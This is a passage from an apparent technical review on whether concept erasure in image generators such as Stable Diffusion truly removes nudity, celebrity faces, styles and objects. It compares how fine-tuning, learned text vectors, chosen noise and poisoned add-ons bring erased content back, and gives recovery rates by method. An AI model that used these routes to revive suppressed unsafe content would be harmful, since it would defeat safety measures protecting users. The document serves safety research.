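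Kim, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev as its developer released it, with no added erasure. After 1,500 steps on Pokémon pictures, it produced more undressed figures, though the researchers show this only in sample images. They did count artists' signatures, which appeared in 3 percent of images before fine-tuning and 25 percent after 2,000 steps when the prompt asked for one, although no Pokémon picture contained any. The developer hasn't published how it made the model safer, so these results are evidence that harmless training can revive suppressed content, but not that it undoes a particular erasure method.

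### Conflicting results for UCE

After erasure with UCE, content barely returns in some of these experiments and returns easily in others, partly because the experiments erased different kinds of content. UCE edits the model's response to particular words, which works well for a name. Even when Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all the weights, erased celebrities stayed below half a percent. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the detection rate for golf balls rose only from 1 to 11 percent. Nudity and violence have no single name, and a prompt can suggest them in many ways. Gao and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning raised UCE's nudity score by about ten points.

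A small rise in score after fine-tuning doesn't show that an erasure method is robust if the starting score was already high, because the method had removed little to begin with. UCE left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 31 percent of images and Picasso's in 51 percent, with CLIP scores near the original model's, so both styles count as revived before any fine-tuning. The result of erasing the same object can also depend on the set-up. UCE left golf balls in 80 percent of images in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), compared with 1 percent in George and colleagues' experiment, probably because the method's settings and the format of its text vectors differed.

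The choice of weights to retrain may explain the rest. Suriyakumar et al. applied LoRA after UCE and found no sign of resurgence. He et al. also used LoRA, but only in the text encoder, and got the worst result of their study. They showed people the images generated from 50 unsafe I2P prompts. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 10 unsafe images and the UCE-edited model produced 2. After harmless fine-tuning on Naruto images, the edited model produced 11 with LoRA, 8 with full training and 5 with DoRA.

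If fine-tuning changes the encoder, the encoder can give the image network a different vector for the same word, one that UCE's edit covers less well. The erased content could then return even though the edited matrices haven't changed.

These counts are uncertain because Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some of the pictures with black squares. It blocked 7 images from the edited model, so the true number of unsafe images was between 2 and 9. The filter blocked none after full training or DoRA, and their totals of 8 and 5 fall inside that range. After LoRA it blocked 4, which puts the true number between 11 and 15, so only LoRA shows a clear increase. On FLUX.1-schnell, where the filter did not affect the counts, the number of unsafe images fell from 11 to 3 after the edit and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. With 50 images per model, a rise from 3 to 7 could easily be chance.

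### Clean data, bad scores and suspicion of an attack

Li and colleagues fine-tuned an AdvUnlearn model using no harmful images and got an inappropriate rate of almost exactly 30 percent. If a company fine-tunes an AdvUnlearn model for a customer and measures the same rate, the score is therefore no evidence that the customer did anything wrong. A reviewer could also look through every picture in the Danbooru set, correctly conclude that none shows nudity, and approve a job that undoes most of the erasure. Inspecting the data can rule out some attacks, but only testing the finished model can show whether it is still safe.

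To test whether suspicious pairs caused the damage, the company could repeat the fine-tuning with similar clean pairs in their place. A much lower score would suggest that the suspicious pairs were responsible. If the score stayed the same, the ordinary images would be enough to explain it, though the pairs might still be poisoned, since a score already at its ceiling can't rise to reflect their effect. Li and colleagues' curves fluctuate during training, so a single repeat could be misleading.

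A method's robustness to harmless data is also a poor predictor of its robustness to poisoned data. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes an experiment that erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained LoRA add-ons on pictures in that style. After 100 steps, the UCE and ESD models produced the style in more than 80 percent of test images, even though UCE ranks near the top for robustness to harmless data. AdvUnlearn, which ranks near the bottom, produced it in only 27.5 percent. The add-ons were in the image network, so the training left AdvUnlearn's hardened text encoder unchanged.

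## Whether erased knowledge was removed or only suppressed

An erased image generator that draws nudity again after a short fine-tuning run may have kept the knowledge in its weights, with the erasure blocking only the usual way to reach it. Or the erasure may have destroyed the knowledge, and the model, which could still draw skin, faces and bodies, learned nudity afresh from a few pictures. Fast relearning doesn't show which happened, because people also fine-tune Stable Diffusion to draw faces that weren't in its training data, using only a handful of photographs.

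### Definitions that an experiment can test

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose they take an erased model and a second model of the same design, whose developers left the content out of the training data. They train both on the same harmful images and count the harmful draws $H$ that each needs before its inappropriate rate reaches a chosen level. The erased model's saving is

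$$s=1-\frac{H_{\text{erased}}}{H_{\text{never}}}$$

The saving $s$ is close to 0 if erasure removed the knowledge, because relearning then takes about as many draws as learning for the first time, and close to 1 if erasure only suppressed it. Suppose the erased model needs 40 draws. If a model that never learned the concept needs 50, $s$ is 0.2 and the erasure removed most of the knowledge. If that model needs 4,000, $s$ is 0.99 and the erasure removed hardly any. Most relearning experiments measure only how many draws the erased model needs, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

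The two models should also draw unrelated subjects equally well. An erasure that damages the whole network could slow all later learning, which would look like removal.

*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, holds the fine-tuning fixed instead of the performance level to be reached. After the same fine-tuning, an erased model should do no better on the forgotten material than a model that never learned it. This test also works with harmless fine-tuning data, which might never bring the model that never learned the material up to a chosen level.

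Some papers use looser criteria. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) counts a concept as not genuinely removed if small changes to the weights and the prompt give it any probability above zero. This criterion is too easy to meet because the starting noise can take any value, so a diffusion model generally gives almost every picture some tiny probability, including pictures of things absent from its training data.

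### What harmless training data cannot teach

The argument for suppression is based on the return of erased content after harmless fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning pictures don't show the content, the model can't have learned it from them, so the erasure must have left knowledge of it in the model. The strength of this argument depends on how specific the content is.

The best evidence that erased knowledge was only suppressed comes from faces. In most of Suriyakumar and colleagues' models, erased celebrities returned after training on pictures of other celebrities. Those pictures don't show what the erased celebrities look like or which names belong to their faces. The return of erased golf balls in George and colleagues' study is nearly as good evidence, since the researchers had screened the training pictures for balls.

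Nudity is less specific, so a model that has learned from swimmers, statues and medical drawings could perhaps put a nude figure together without having seen one. Nudity also returned after Kim, Choi and colleagues trained an erased model on Pokémon pictures. A model can't learn about human skin from cartoon creatures, so it must have used knowledge it already had. But that knowledge may have been general anatomy, which the erasure never targeted and which a model trained without nudity would also have. To rule this out, someone would have to train such a model on the same Pokémon pictures and check whether it produces nudity.

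A generator trained without unsafe images could probably still produce some before any poisoned fine-tuning. The one that Friedrich and colleagues trained this way still produced some unsafe output, although part of that may be detector error. The problem could be worse for violence, because knives, crowds and red liquid are ordinary subjects that no data filter would remove.

### Reaching erased content with the weights frozen

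Fine-tuning might teach the model something new, so one precaution is to leave the weights unchanged. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) did this in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, setting fine-tuning aside as a trivial way to undo an erasure. They searched for a text vector, used like a new word, that would make an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce the erased content.

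They tested seven methods, five of which change the weights. On average across those five, a classifier recognised the erased object in 3.5 percent of images made with an ordinary prompt and 50 percent of images made with a learned vector. The figure for the original model was 78 percent. For the faces of two actors, the average rose from 1.5 percent with an ordinary prompt to 63 percent with a learned vector, compared with 91 percent for the original model.

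Pham and colleagues report nudity results averaged over all seven methods. Ordinary I2P prompts gave about 100 detected body parts with the original model and 26 with the erased ones. With the learned vector added to every prompt, the erased models gave 171. This probably exceeded the original model's count because the vector adds a request for nudity to the many I2P prompts that lack one.

A text vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds only 768 numbers, so most of the detail in the pictures has to come from the model's weights. But the search for a vector uses example pictures of the erased content, and the vector might combine familiar parts into something the model has never generated.

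Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros. Searching for a vector that produces zeros worked worse in the model that had never seen one. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the search worked worse for two film characters who were rare or absent in a large collection of web images than for two who appeared there often. These controls support suppression, because the success of a learned vector seems to depend on what the model saw in training. The evidence is weak, however, because it consists of sample pictures without any rates, and the comparison didn't include a digit model that had been trained on zeros and then had them erased.

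The same researchers found that vectors learned in an erased model also worked in the original. They took this as evidence that the erasure had only moved the concept elsewhere among the text vectors. But an erased model shares nearly all its knowledge with the original, so a vector that built the concept from general parts would probably work in both.

Learned vectors brought the two actors back in 62 percent of a UCE model's images, even though celebrities erased with UCE hardly returned after harmless fine-tuning in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiment. Unless the vectors taught the model those faces, the knowledge had only been suppressed, and harmless training had failed to revive it.

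### Starting noise, chosen and unchosen

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) looked for remaining knowledge by computing, for each picture of an erased concept, a starting noise from which an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 would rebuild it. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, though not every method on every concept. The rebuilt pictures were close to the originals, with a typical error of at most about 6 percent of the brightness range.

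An exact copy would mean little if it required a freak starting noise that random sampling would never produce. The researchers therefore measured how likely each noise was, and compared the erased concept with ordinary photographs:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\ell_E,\ell_N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(\ell_R,\ell_N)}$$

Here $\ell_E$ is the distribution of negative log-likelihoods of the starting noises for pictures of the erased concept, $\ell_R$ is the same for ordinary photographs, and $\ell_N$ is the same for fresh random noise. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. A value near 1 means the erased concept is about as close to random noise as ordinary photographs are. The highest value in the study was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and even there the likelihoods for pictures of the erased concept and ordinary photographs overlapped. Many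 erased models scored about the same as the unmodified one.

This is weaker evidence for suppression than it appears. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it can encode the whole picture. A model might therefore rebuild a photograph without having learned its subject. Rusanovsky and colleagues say they count a model's ability to generalise as memory, so their test isn't meant to separate the two explanations.

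*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) proposes a related distinction between "short-term" and "long-term" forgetting. Forgetting is short-term if the erased model can still rebuild pictures of the concept from a computed starting noise, and long-term if that noise departs from the original model's. This definition has the same limitation, because it compares the erased model with the original instead of with one that never learned the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* also reports recovery through chosen starting noise, across eight erasure methods, but the search used the original model's predictions as a guide, so the recovered knowledge may have come from them.

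Tests with random noise, rather than deliberately chosen noise, give much better evidence. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested erased models with ordinary prompts and random noise, and nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images still contained the erased concept. The researchers then looked only at prompts that had passed a benchmark, which uses one fixed starting noise for each prompt. With other random noise, the concept came back in up to 55 percent of images, depending on the erasure method.

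This test involves no training, example pictures or learned vectors, so the models could draw only on the prompt and their existing weights. Some erasures were therefore less complete than their scores indicated, even before anyone retrained the models. General knowledge of anatomy could explain some of the nudity, but a model that had lost everything specific to the subject would be unlikely to produce it so often.

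### Fine-tuning as the reverse of erasure

Kim, Choi and colleagues' Pokémon add-on came from harmless fine-tuning. If it brought nudity back by cancelling the LoRA erasure, it should contain something like the erasure in reverse, and subtracting it from a model should make the model safer.

Kim, Choi and colleagues subtracted the add-on trained on Pokémon pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had no safety add-on, and the model drew less nudity even when users prompted for it. They write that the subtraction suppressed nudity "to some extent". The Pokémon pictures contain no information about nudity, so the effect probably came from the Pokémon add-on's adjustment to the erasure.

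They show this only in sample images, however, and subtracting any add-on may disturb how a model draws people. A Pokémon add-on trained without the safety add-on would have been the right control. Their sneaker experiment included such a control, and its result agreed with this one. The two results suggest that fine-tuning restored the model's old knowledge rather than teaching it again. Both concern erasure by LoRA, so they may not apply to methods that change all the weights.

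### A case with the right comparison

Siddiqui and colleagues could run the full comparison because they worked with small image classifiers, which name what is in a picture and take little compute to train from scratch. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. They made a trained classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, then fine-tuned it on the remaining data. For comparison, they trained another classifier from scratch without the 500 pictures and fine-tuned it the same way.

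After the forgetting step, the first classifier recognised about half of the forgotten airplanes. Fine-tuning on the remaining data alone raised this to nearly 100 percent for several forgetting methods. The comparison model started slightly below 50 percent and stayed there. Both models had the same fine-tuning data, so the difference of about 50 points must come from information that the forgetting step had left behind.

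The researchers also added 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the fine-tuning data and tested the models on other forgotten pictures. This raised the comparison model's score slightly. When the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, the comparison model's score didn't rise at all, but many of the models that had supposedly forgotten the pictures reached nearly 100 percent again. The pattern also held for a larger classifier and other picture collections.

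The experiment clearly shows suppression only for unusual pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical airplanes, the comparison model recognised nearly all of them from the start, although it had never been trained on them. The same happened with airplanes chosen at random, since most of those are typical. This left no gap to measure, so the return of the forgotten ability was not evidence that a model had stored anything about those particular pictures.

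It is unclear which of these cases nudity resembles. An actor's face is like an unusual airplane, because a model can't infer it from other faces. A nude figure may be more like a typical airplane. In that case, a model trained without nudity would learn it almost as quickly as an erased model relearns it, and the saving $s$ would be small. The erasure would then count as removal, but a few harmful images would still make the model unsafe.

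The remaining data consisted of pictures the classifier had originally trained on. When the researchers used new pictures of the same kind instead, the forgotten ability came back somewhat less strongly. People who fine-tune an image generator mostly use new pictures, so the effect may be smaller for them.

### Disrupted guidance or lowered likelihood

Erasure methods may also differ in how much they remove. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between methods that disrupt the prompt's guidance and methods that lower the likelihood of the concept itself. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

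$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model draws the image without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt fits the image. Disrupted guidance changes how the model uses $p(c\mid x)$, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches, although the model can still draw one. ESD's target distribution, which divides by a power of $p(c\mid x)$, is an example. Lowered likelihood reduces $p(x)$ for all pictures of churches, whatever the prompt. In the published abstract, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues add that this may remove the concept entirely.

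The researchers tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three painting styles. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead gives the percentage in which it recognised concepts that should have survived. For the "unfinished image" test, the original model completed the first 5 of 50 generation steps and the erased model did the rest. For "extra noise", the researchers added random noise during generation. The task vector method trains a model on the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts before it erases.

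| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned text vector | Adversarial prompt | Unfinished image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
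| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven erasure methods appear successful when tested with an ordinary prompt, but their results differ on the other tests. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that UCE and both ESD variants mainly disrupt guidance, while gradient ascent lowers the likelihood of the concept. Task vectors and STEREO are harder to classify. STEREO resists learned vectors, but its score rose from 3 to 21 percent when the original model completed 10 steps instead of 5. The task vector model also resisted learned vectors, but it filled in the missing part of a famous Van Gogh painting recognisably.

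As the researchers made the erasure stronger, models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one nearby subject as a replacement, as one would expect if the prompt still guided them towards a concept they could no longer draw. The ESD models instead drew a wide mixture of pictures, much as they would without a prompt.

The learned vectors and the unfinished images could both bring in outside information, because the vectors come from example pictures and the images come from the original model. Extra noise carries no such information, which makes it the cleanest of these tests. However, the researchers ran it several times and kept the image that best matched the erased concept, so its scores are higher than a user would see from a single attempt.

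Methods that resisted recovery also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other things. After gradient ascent, the model drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent after UCE. Pham and colleagues similarly found that the few erased models that defeated their search often drew poor pictures in general. Damage can't fully explain the resistance, though, because the gradient ascent model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably but almost none of the erased ones.

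Disrupting guidance suppresses a concept, since the model can still draw it. Lowering a concept's likelihood may remove it, but these tests can't confirm that because the researchers never retrained the models. A concept very unlikely under every prompt could still come back after a few training steps. Siddiqui and colleagues expect this of gradient ascent, because it controls a model's outputs but not where its weights end up. The tests also didn't cover nudity or violence, and Lu, Kriplani and colleagues mention violence as an example of an abstract idea they did not study.

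### Retraining, and the comparison that is missing

Liu and Zhang retrained erased models and conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to bring them back in two ways. One method used pictures of the object, while the other trained the model towards a computed target without needing such pictures.

| Erasure | Original model | After erasure | Retrained with pictures | Retrained towards a target |
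|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

The percentages measure how often a classifier recognised the erased object. Bringing back one of the objects took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. This shows that the erasure is easy to reverse in practice, but not that the knowledge survived, because Liu and Zhang did not measure how long a model takes to learn an object it has never seen.

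Their results for painting styles suggest that retraining taught the model something new. The original model's pictures had an average similarity of 0.22 to a description of the style. This fell to 0.09 after erasure with ESD, then rose to 0.67 after retraining on pictures, about three times the original value. Recovering old knowledge should return a model to about its original score, so the excess must come from the new pictures or from a flaw in the scoring.

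Training towards a target avoids pictures, but if the original model supplied the target, it could also have supplied the erased knowledge. The formula for the target appears to use the original model's predictions, although the text describes the signal as internal to the erased model. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brought erased concepts back on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX.1-dev, but it also trained the erased model towards the outputs of an unerased one.

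None of the studies cited here compares how quickly or easily an erased image generator relearns content with how a generator never trained on that content learns it. Even so, the evidence for suppression is strong for specific faces and objects, because harmless pictures could not have taught a generator to produce them. For nudity, the main evidence is that it returned after training on Pokémon images and under ordinary random noise. There is less evidence about violence, because Kim, Choi and colleagues used Q16 to score harmful content in general, not violence alone.

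Friedrich and colleagues have already done part of the missing experiment by training otherwise identical generators on data with and without unsafe images. A researcher could erase unsafe content from a generator trained with those images, then fine-tune it and the one trained without them, once on harmful pictures and once on harmless ones. If the erased model relearned unsafe content much faster than the other model learned it, the erasure had only suppressed its knowledge. If both learned at the same speed, erasure would have worked as well as leaving the images out of the training data, and neither method would protect a model for long.

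Even then, the comparison would depend on how thoroughly the researchers had cleaned the training data. Pham and colleagues point out that standard filters left many offensive images in LAION-400M, a widely used training dataset. A generator that had seen a few hundred missed images would learn the erased concept faster than one that had seen none, making the erasure look more effective than it was. To filter out violence, the researchers would first have to decide which images count as violent.

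## Why small weight changes undo erasure

Erasure makes only a small change to a large network, so a small change can also reverse it. That alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning moves the weights back toward the original model, since they could move the same distance in many other directions. Researchers have suggested that fine-tuning happens to move the weights along the erased directions, that almost any change to the erased model's weights weakens the erasure, or that the weights never reached a stable point and drift back once the erasure training stops.

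### Overlap with the erased directions

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a model simple enough for exact proofs. It has a single weight matrix $W$ and no captions, and it estimates the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. The erased concept is a set of directions $\mathcal C$ in the space of pictures. Erasure has succeeded if the model predicts no noise along any of them, which means $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, where $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal C$. The fine-tuning gradients span another set of directions, $\mathcal S$. The overlap of the two sets is a smallest eigenvalue:

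$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S})$$

If $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal C$ are single lines, $\gamma$ is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so an overlap of 0.01 means an angle of about 84 degrees.

A lower bound on the gradient follows:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W L_t\rVert_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side is the size of the part of the fine-tuning gradient that points into the erased directions. The guaranteed minimum grows with the overlap and with the amount of noise in the picture. A related bound concerns the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta W$:

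$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\Delta W\rVert_F\;\ge\;\frac{2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\bar\alpha_t\lambda_{\mathcal C}+(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here $\lambda_{\mathcal C}$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along the erased directions. If the images vary little along these directions, the loss has low curvature there, and the same gradient moves the weights further.

With $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the gradient bound is $2\times0.707\times0.1=0.141$. The update bound is $0.141/0.55=0.257$ for a variance of 0.1 and $0.141/2.5=0.057$ for a variance of 4. But the proof in the paper's appendix has an extra 2 in the denominator, so it establishes only half of these values, 0.129 and 0.028. The proof also covers only the step along the gradient that lowers the loss the most, and fine-tuning with a small learning rate takes shorter steps.

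The bound in Suriyakumar and colleagues' paper doesn't establish their conclusion that any overlap, however small, makes some resurgence inevitable. Suppose the erased direction is east–west and the fine-tuning gradients span the whole ground plane. The plane contains the erased direction, but it also contains north–south, which is at right angles to it. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the bound doesn't guarantee any resurgence. The same happens whenever $\mathcal S$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal C$, which seems likely when someone fine-tunes on a varied set of pictures. Even this reading favors the bound, because it considers only directions in $\mathcal S$. Over the whole space, the smallest eigenvalue is zero unless the erased directions fill that space.

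A lemma in the same appendix leads to a stronger result that doesn't depend on overlap. For a single erased direction, the gradient along it has size exactly $2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, or 1.41 in the worked case, whatever the fine-tuning pictures show. Random noise has a component in every direction, so a model that predicts no noise along the erased directions can always lower its loss by learning to predict some. Fine-tuning the linear model therefore always moves its weights in the erased directions.

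But this movement need not bring the concept back. If the fine-tuning pictures contain nothing along an erased direction, the best linear model removes everything along it as noise, so the concept stays out of its pictures. The bounds therefore measure how much the weights change, not whether the content returns. Oddly, for a given overlap, the guaranteed change is largest for pictures that vary least along the erased directions, whereas Kim, Choi and colleagues found that pictures closer to the erased content restored more of it.

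### Overlap inside a real layer

The idea is more convincing for a single layer of a real network. Let $u_i$ be the layer's input for training example $i$, and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. To a first approximation, a training step changes the output for an erased concept's vector $e$ by

$$\Delta W\,e=-\eta\sum_i\delta_i\,(u_i^\top e)$$

An example whose input is at right angles to $e$ contributes nothing. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) use this argument for language models, reasoning that fine-tuning can't change weights that its data never activate, so an edit to those weights survives. They add that the argument weakens when the attacker also has some of the forgotten data, because that data activates those weights again.

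This would explain why UCE withstands harmless data better than harmful data. UCE edits the cross-attention layers' response to one text vector, and captions about other subjects probably overlap little with that vector. A poisoned sample's caption overlaps with it almost completely if it names the erased concept. In one test, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model after using UCE to erase 100 celebrities. The celebrities appeared in only 0.1 percent of images when fine-tuning changed just the cross-attention layers, which UCE had edited, and in 0.3 percent when it changed all the weights.

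Another of their results fits this explanation less well. Erasing more concepts adds directions to $\mathcal C$, which can only increase the overlap, so more of the erased content should return. This happened with ESD but not with the other six methods. Some of those may have had little room to change because nearly all or nearly none of the erased content was already returning.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* comes closest to directly testing whether overlap causes erased concepts to return. The researchers trained erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 further, restricting weight changes to input directions that visually similar subjects hardly use. If overlap causes the return, fine-tuning on other subjects should undo less of the erasure after this extra training. They fine-tuned the models on a sequence of ten related concepts, as in *The Illusion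 of Unlearning*. For Van Gogh's style, which ESD-u had erased, the highest recognition rate during fine-tuning was 71 percent without the extra training and 29 percent with it.

After ESD-u erased golf balls, they usually counted as revived once the model had been fine-tuned on one concept. Extra training that blocked directions used by other sports balls delayed this to the second concept, while blocking those used by pearls, eggs and other things that look like golf balls delayed it to the fourth. The overlap that matters therefore seems to be visual. With ESD-x, however, golf balls returned after the fourth concept with or without the extra training, at every setting the researchers tried. The main results also lack a run with the same extra training but no blocked directions, so some of the benefit may come from additional erasure.

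### A sharply curved harmfulness loss

Li and colleagues study the weights near those of the erased model, rather than the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model. Their harmfulness loss is the negative of the ordinary diffusion loss on harmful image-caption pairs, $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)=-L(\theta;D_h)$. It is low when the model predicts the noise in harmful images badly, and it rises as the model relearns those images.

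Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\xi$. For a small change, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\xi)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\approx\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)^\top\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top\nabla^2L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\,\xi$$

The first term depends on the slope at the erased weights and the second on the curvature. Li and colleagues assume that $\xi$ is random, with an average of zero and an equal spread in every direction. The slope term then averages out, which leaves their proposition:

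$$\mathbb E\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\xi)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of the change. The trace adds up the curvatures in all directions, so dividing it by $d$ gives the average curvature. If erasure leaves the model at the bottom of a narrow valley in the harmfulness loss, even a small random change to the weights raises that loss noticeably.

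A deliberate attack violates the assumption because it moves the weights in the direction that restores harmful content. Suppose the slope and the average curvature are both 1 and the change has a length of 0.1. A random change raises the harmfulness loss by 0.005 on average, while a change straight up the slope raises it by about 0.1, roughly twenty times as much. Halving the length cuts the effect of the random change to a quarter, but cuts the effect of the directed change only to about half. Direction therefore matters more relative to curvature as the weight change gets smaller.

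Harmless fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random, since it follows the gradient of its own loss. The choice of data also matters. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model erased with AdvUnlearn regained far more of the erased content when fine-tuned on DiffusionDB than on DreamBench++, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest that existing methods may be fragile because their solutions are sharp, not because of the fine-tuning data. But sharpness alone could explain the difference only if DiffusionDB moved the weights much further, and they don't report the distances.

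Li and colleagues also use the proposition to explain why low curvature might help against poisoned data, arguing that harmful images would produce only weak gradients in a flat region. But curvature measures how quickly a slope changes, not how steep it is, so gradients can be large where curvature is low, as on a steeply tilted plane. A low trace doesn't guarantee low curvature either, because large positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the sum, as they acknowledge.

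The theory helps to explain why a good safety score doesn't predict robustness, because the height of a surface at one point doesn't determine its shape nearby. RACE, another erasure method, had an inappropriate rate of 3.1 percent before fine-tuning and 21.7 percent after training on DiffusionDB. RECE started slightly higher, at 4.3 percent, but reached only 11.6 percent. One would expect the same pattern if overlap were the cause. Li and colleagues didn't measure the curvature of any erased model and describe their analysis as qualitative. They suspect that common optimisers tend to find sharply curved solutions, but this can't be why UCE is fragile, since UCE solves an equation for its weights instead of using an optimiser.

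### Unfinished optimisation

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that many erased models never converge to a new minimum. Gradient ascent increases an error that has no upper limit, so its loss can't converge. Other methods train the model to respond to a harmful image and its caption as it would to the same image with a harmless caption. When the image contains little noise, the harmful content is still visible, so the prediction for the harmless caption is a poor target. Yuan and colleagues argue that this loss doesn't converge either. Meanwhile, the retain term keeps the weights near their original values. Later fine-tuning on ordinary images uses only the ordinary training loss, which moves the weights back towards their original minimum.

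In the one-weight example from the discussion of retain terms, the forget term is $w^2$, the retain term is $(w-1)^2$, and the weight settles at 0.5. Continuing to train on the retain term alone pulls the weight toward 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after ten steps the weight is at about 0.95.

In this example, the weight drifted back even though the erasure loss had converged completely. For erasure to last, the erased model must also be at or near a minimum of the ordinary loss.

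Yuan and colleagues tested their argument on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on a collection of painting styles. They erased Van Gogh's style, then trained the model further on images in other styles. They measured the percentage of images for which Van Gogh's style was among a classifier's top three guesses. The table gives the highest percentage reached during the further training for each erasure method. Before that training, the percentage was 2 or less for every method. Concept ablation (CA) trains the model to draw something more general in place of the unwanted concept.

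| Method | Short erasure | Twice as long | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| Scissorhands | 60 | 35 | 12 |

Longer erasure helped SalUn and Scissorhands a great deal but made little difference to the other methods. DiMUM, which Yuan and colleagues designed to have a convergent loss, held up best.

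They ran a similar test on a small generator that draws tiny pictures in ten classes. After erasing one class, they trained the model on the other nine for at least three times as many steps as the erasure had taken. After the longer SalUn erasure, the best recovery rates ranged from 19 to 81 percent, depending on the class. When they used new pictures of the nine classes instead of the original training pictures, the range was 4 to 69 percent. The lower range fits the idea that the weights drift back toward their original values, because those values were close to a minimum of the training loss on the original pictures.

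The evidence that convergence makes the difference is weaker. Yuan and colleagues measured convergence by how often the model still drew the replacement style after the further training. A model that has gone back to Van Gogh's style has mostly stopped drawing the replacement, so this measure would track relearning whatever the cause. A better test would measure the gradient of the ordinary loss before the further training begins. ESD also fits the theory poorly. Its basic form has no retain term and takes its target from a frozen copy of the model, so its loss can converge, yet ESD was among the easiest methods to reverse.

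The original, unerased model generated the images used for fine-tuning on painting styles. Training on these images may move the weights further towards the original model's than training on photographs from elsewhere would. Yuan and colleagues didn't test nudity or violence, and they don't report whether the weights moved closer to the original ones.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found little sign in language models that erasures are harder to reverse when they move the weights further, as they should be if drifting back were the whole explanation. Two unlearning methods moved the weights of a one-billion-parameter model almost the same distance (0.75 and 0.77), but after retraining, the score for reproducing forgotten text rose by 0.12 with one method and 0.42 with the other. Across 24 models, distance had a rank correlation of only −0.10 with the amount relearned, compared with −0.74 for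 a measure of which weights had changed. That measure mainly separates edits to a few selected weights from edits spread across the network, and it doesn't explain the difference between the two unlearning methods.

How far the weights have moved may also be a poor measure of how much erased material has returned. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that unlearning progresses nonlinearly between the original model and the unlearned one. A model whose weights have moved halfway back to their original values may therefore have regained much more or less than half of the erased material.

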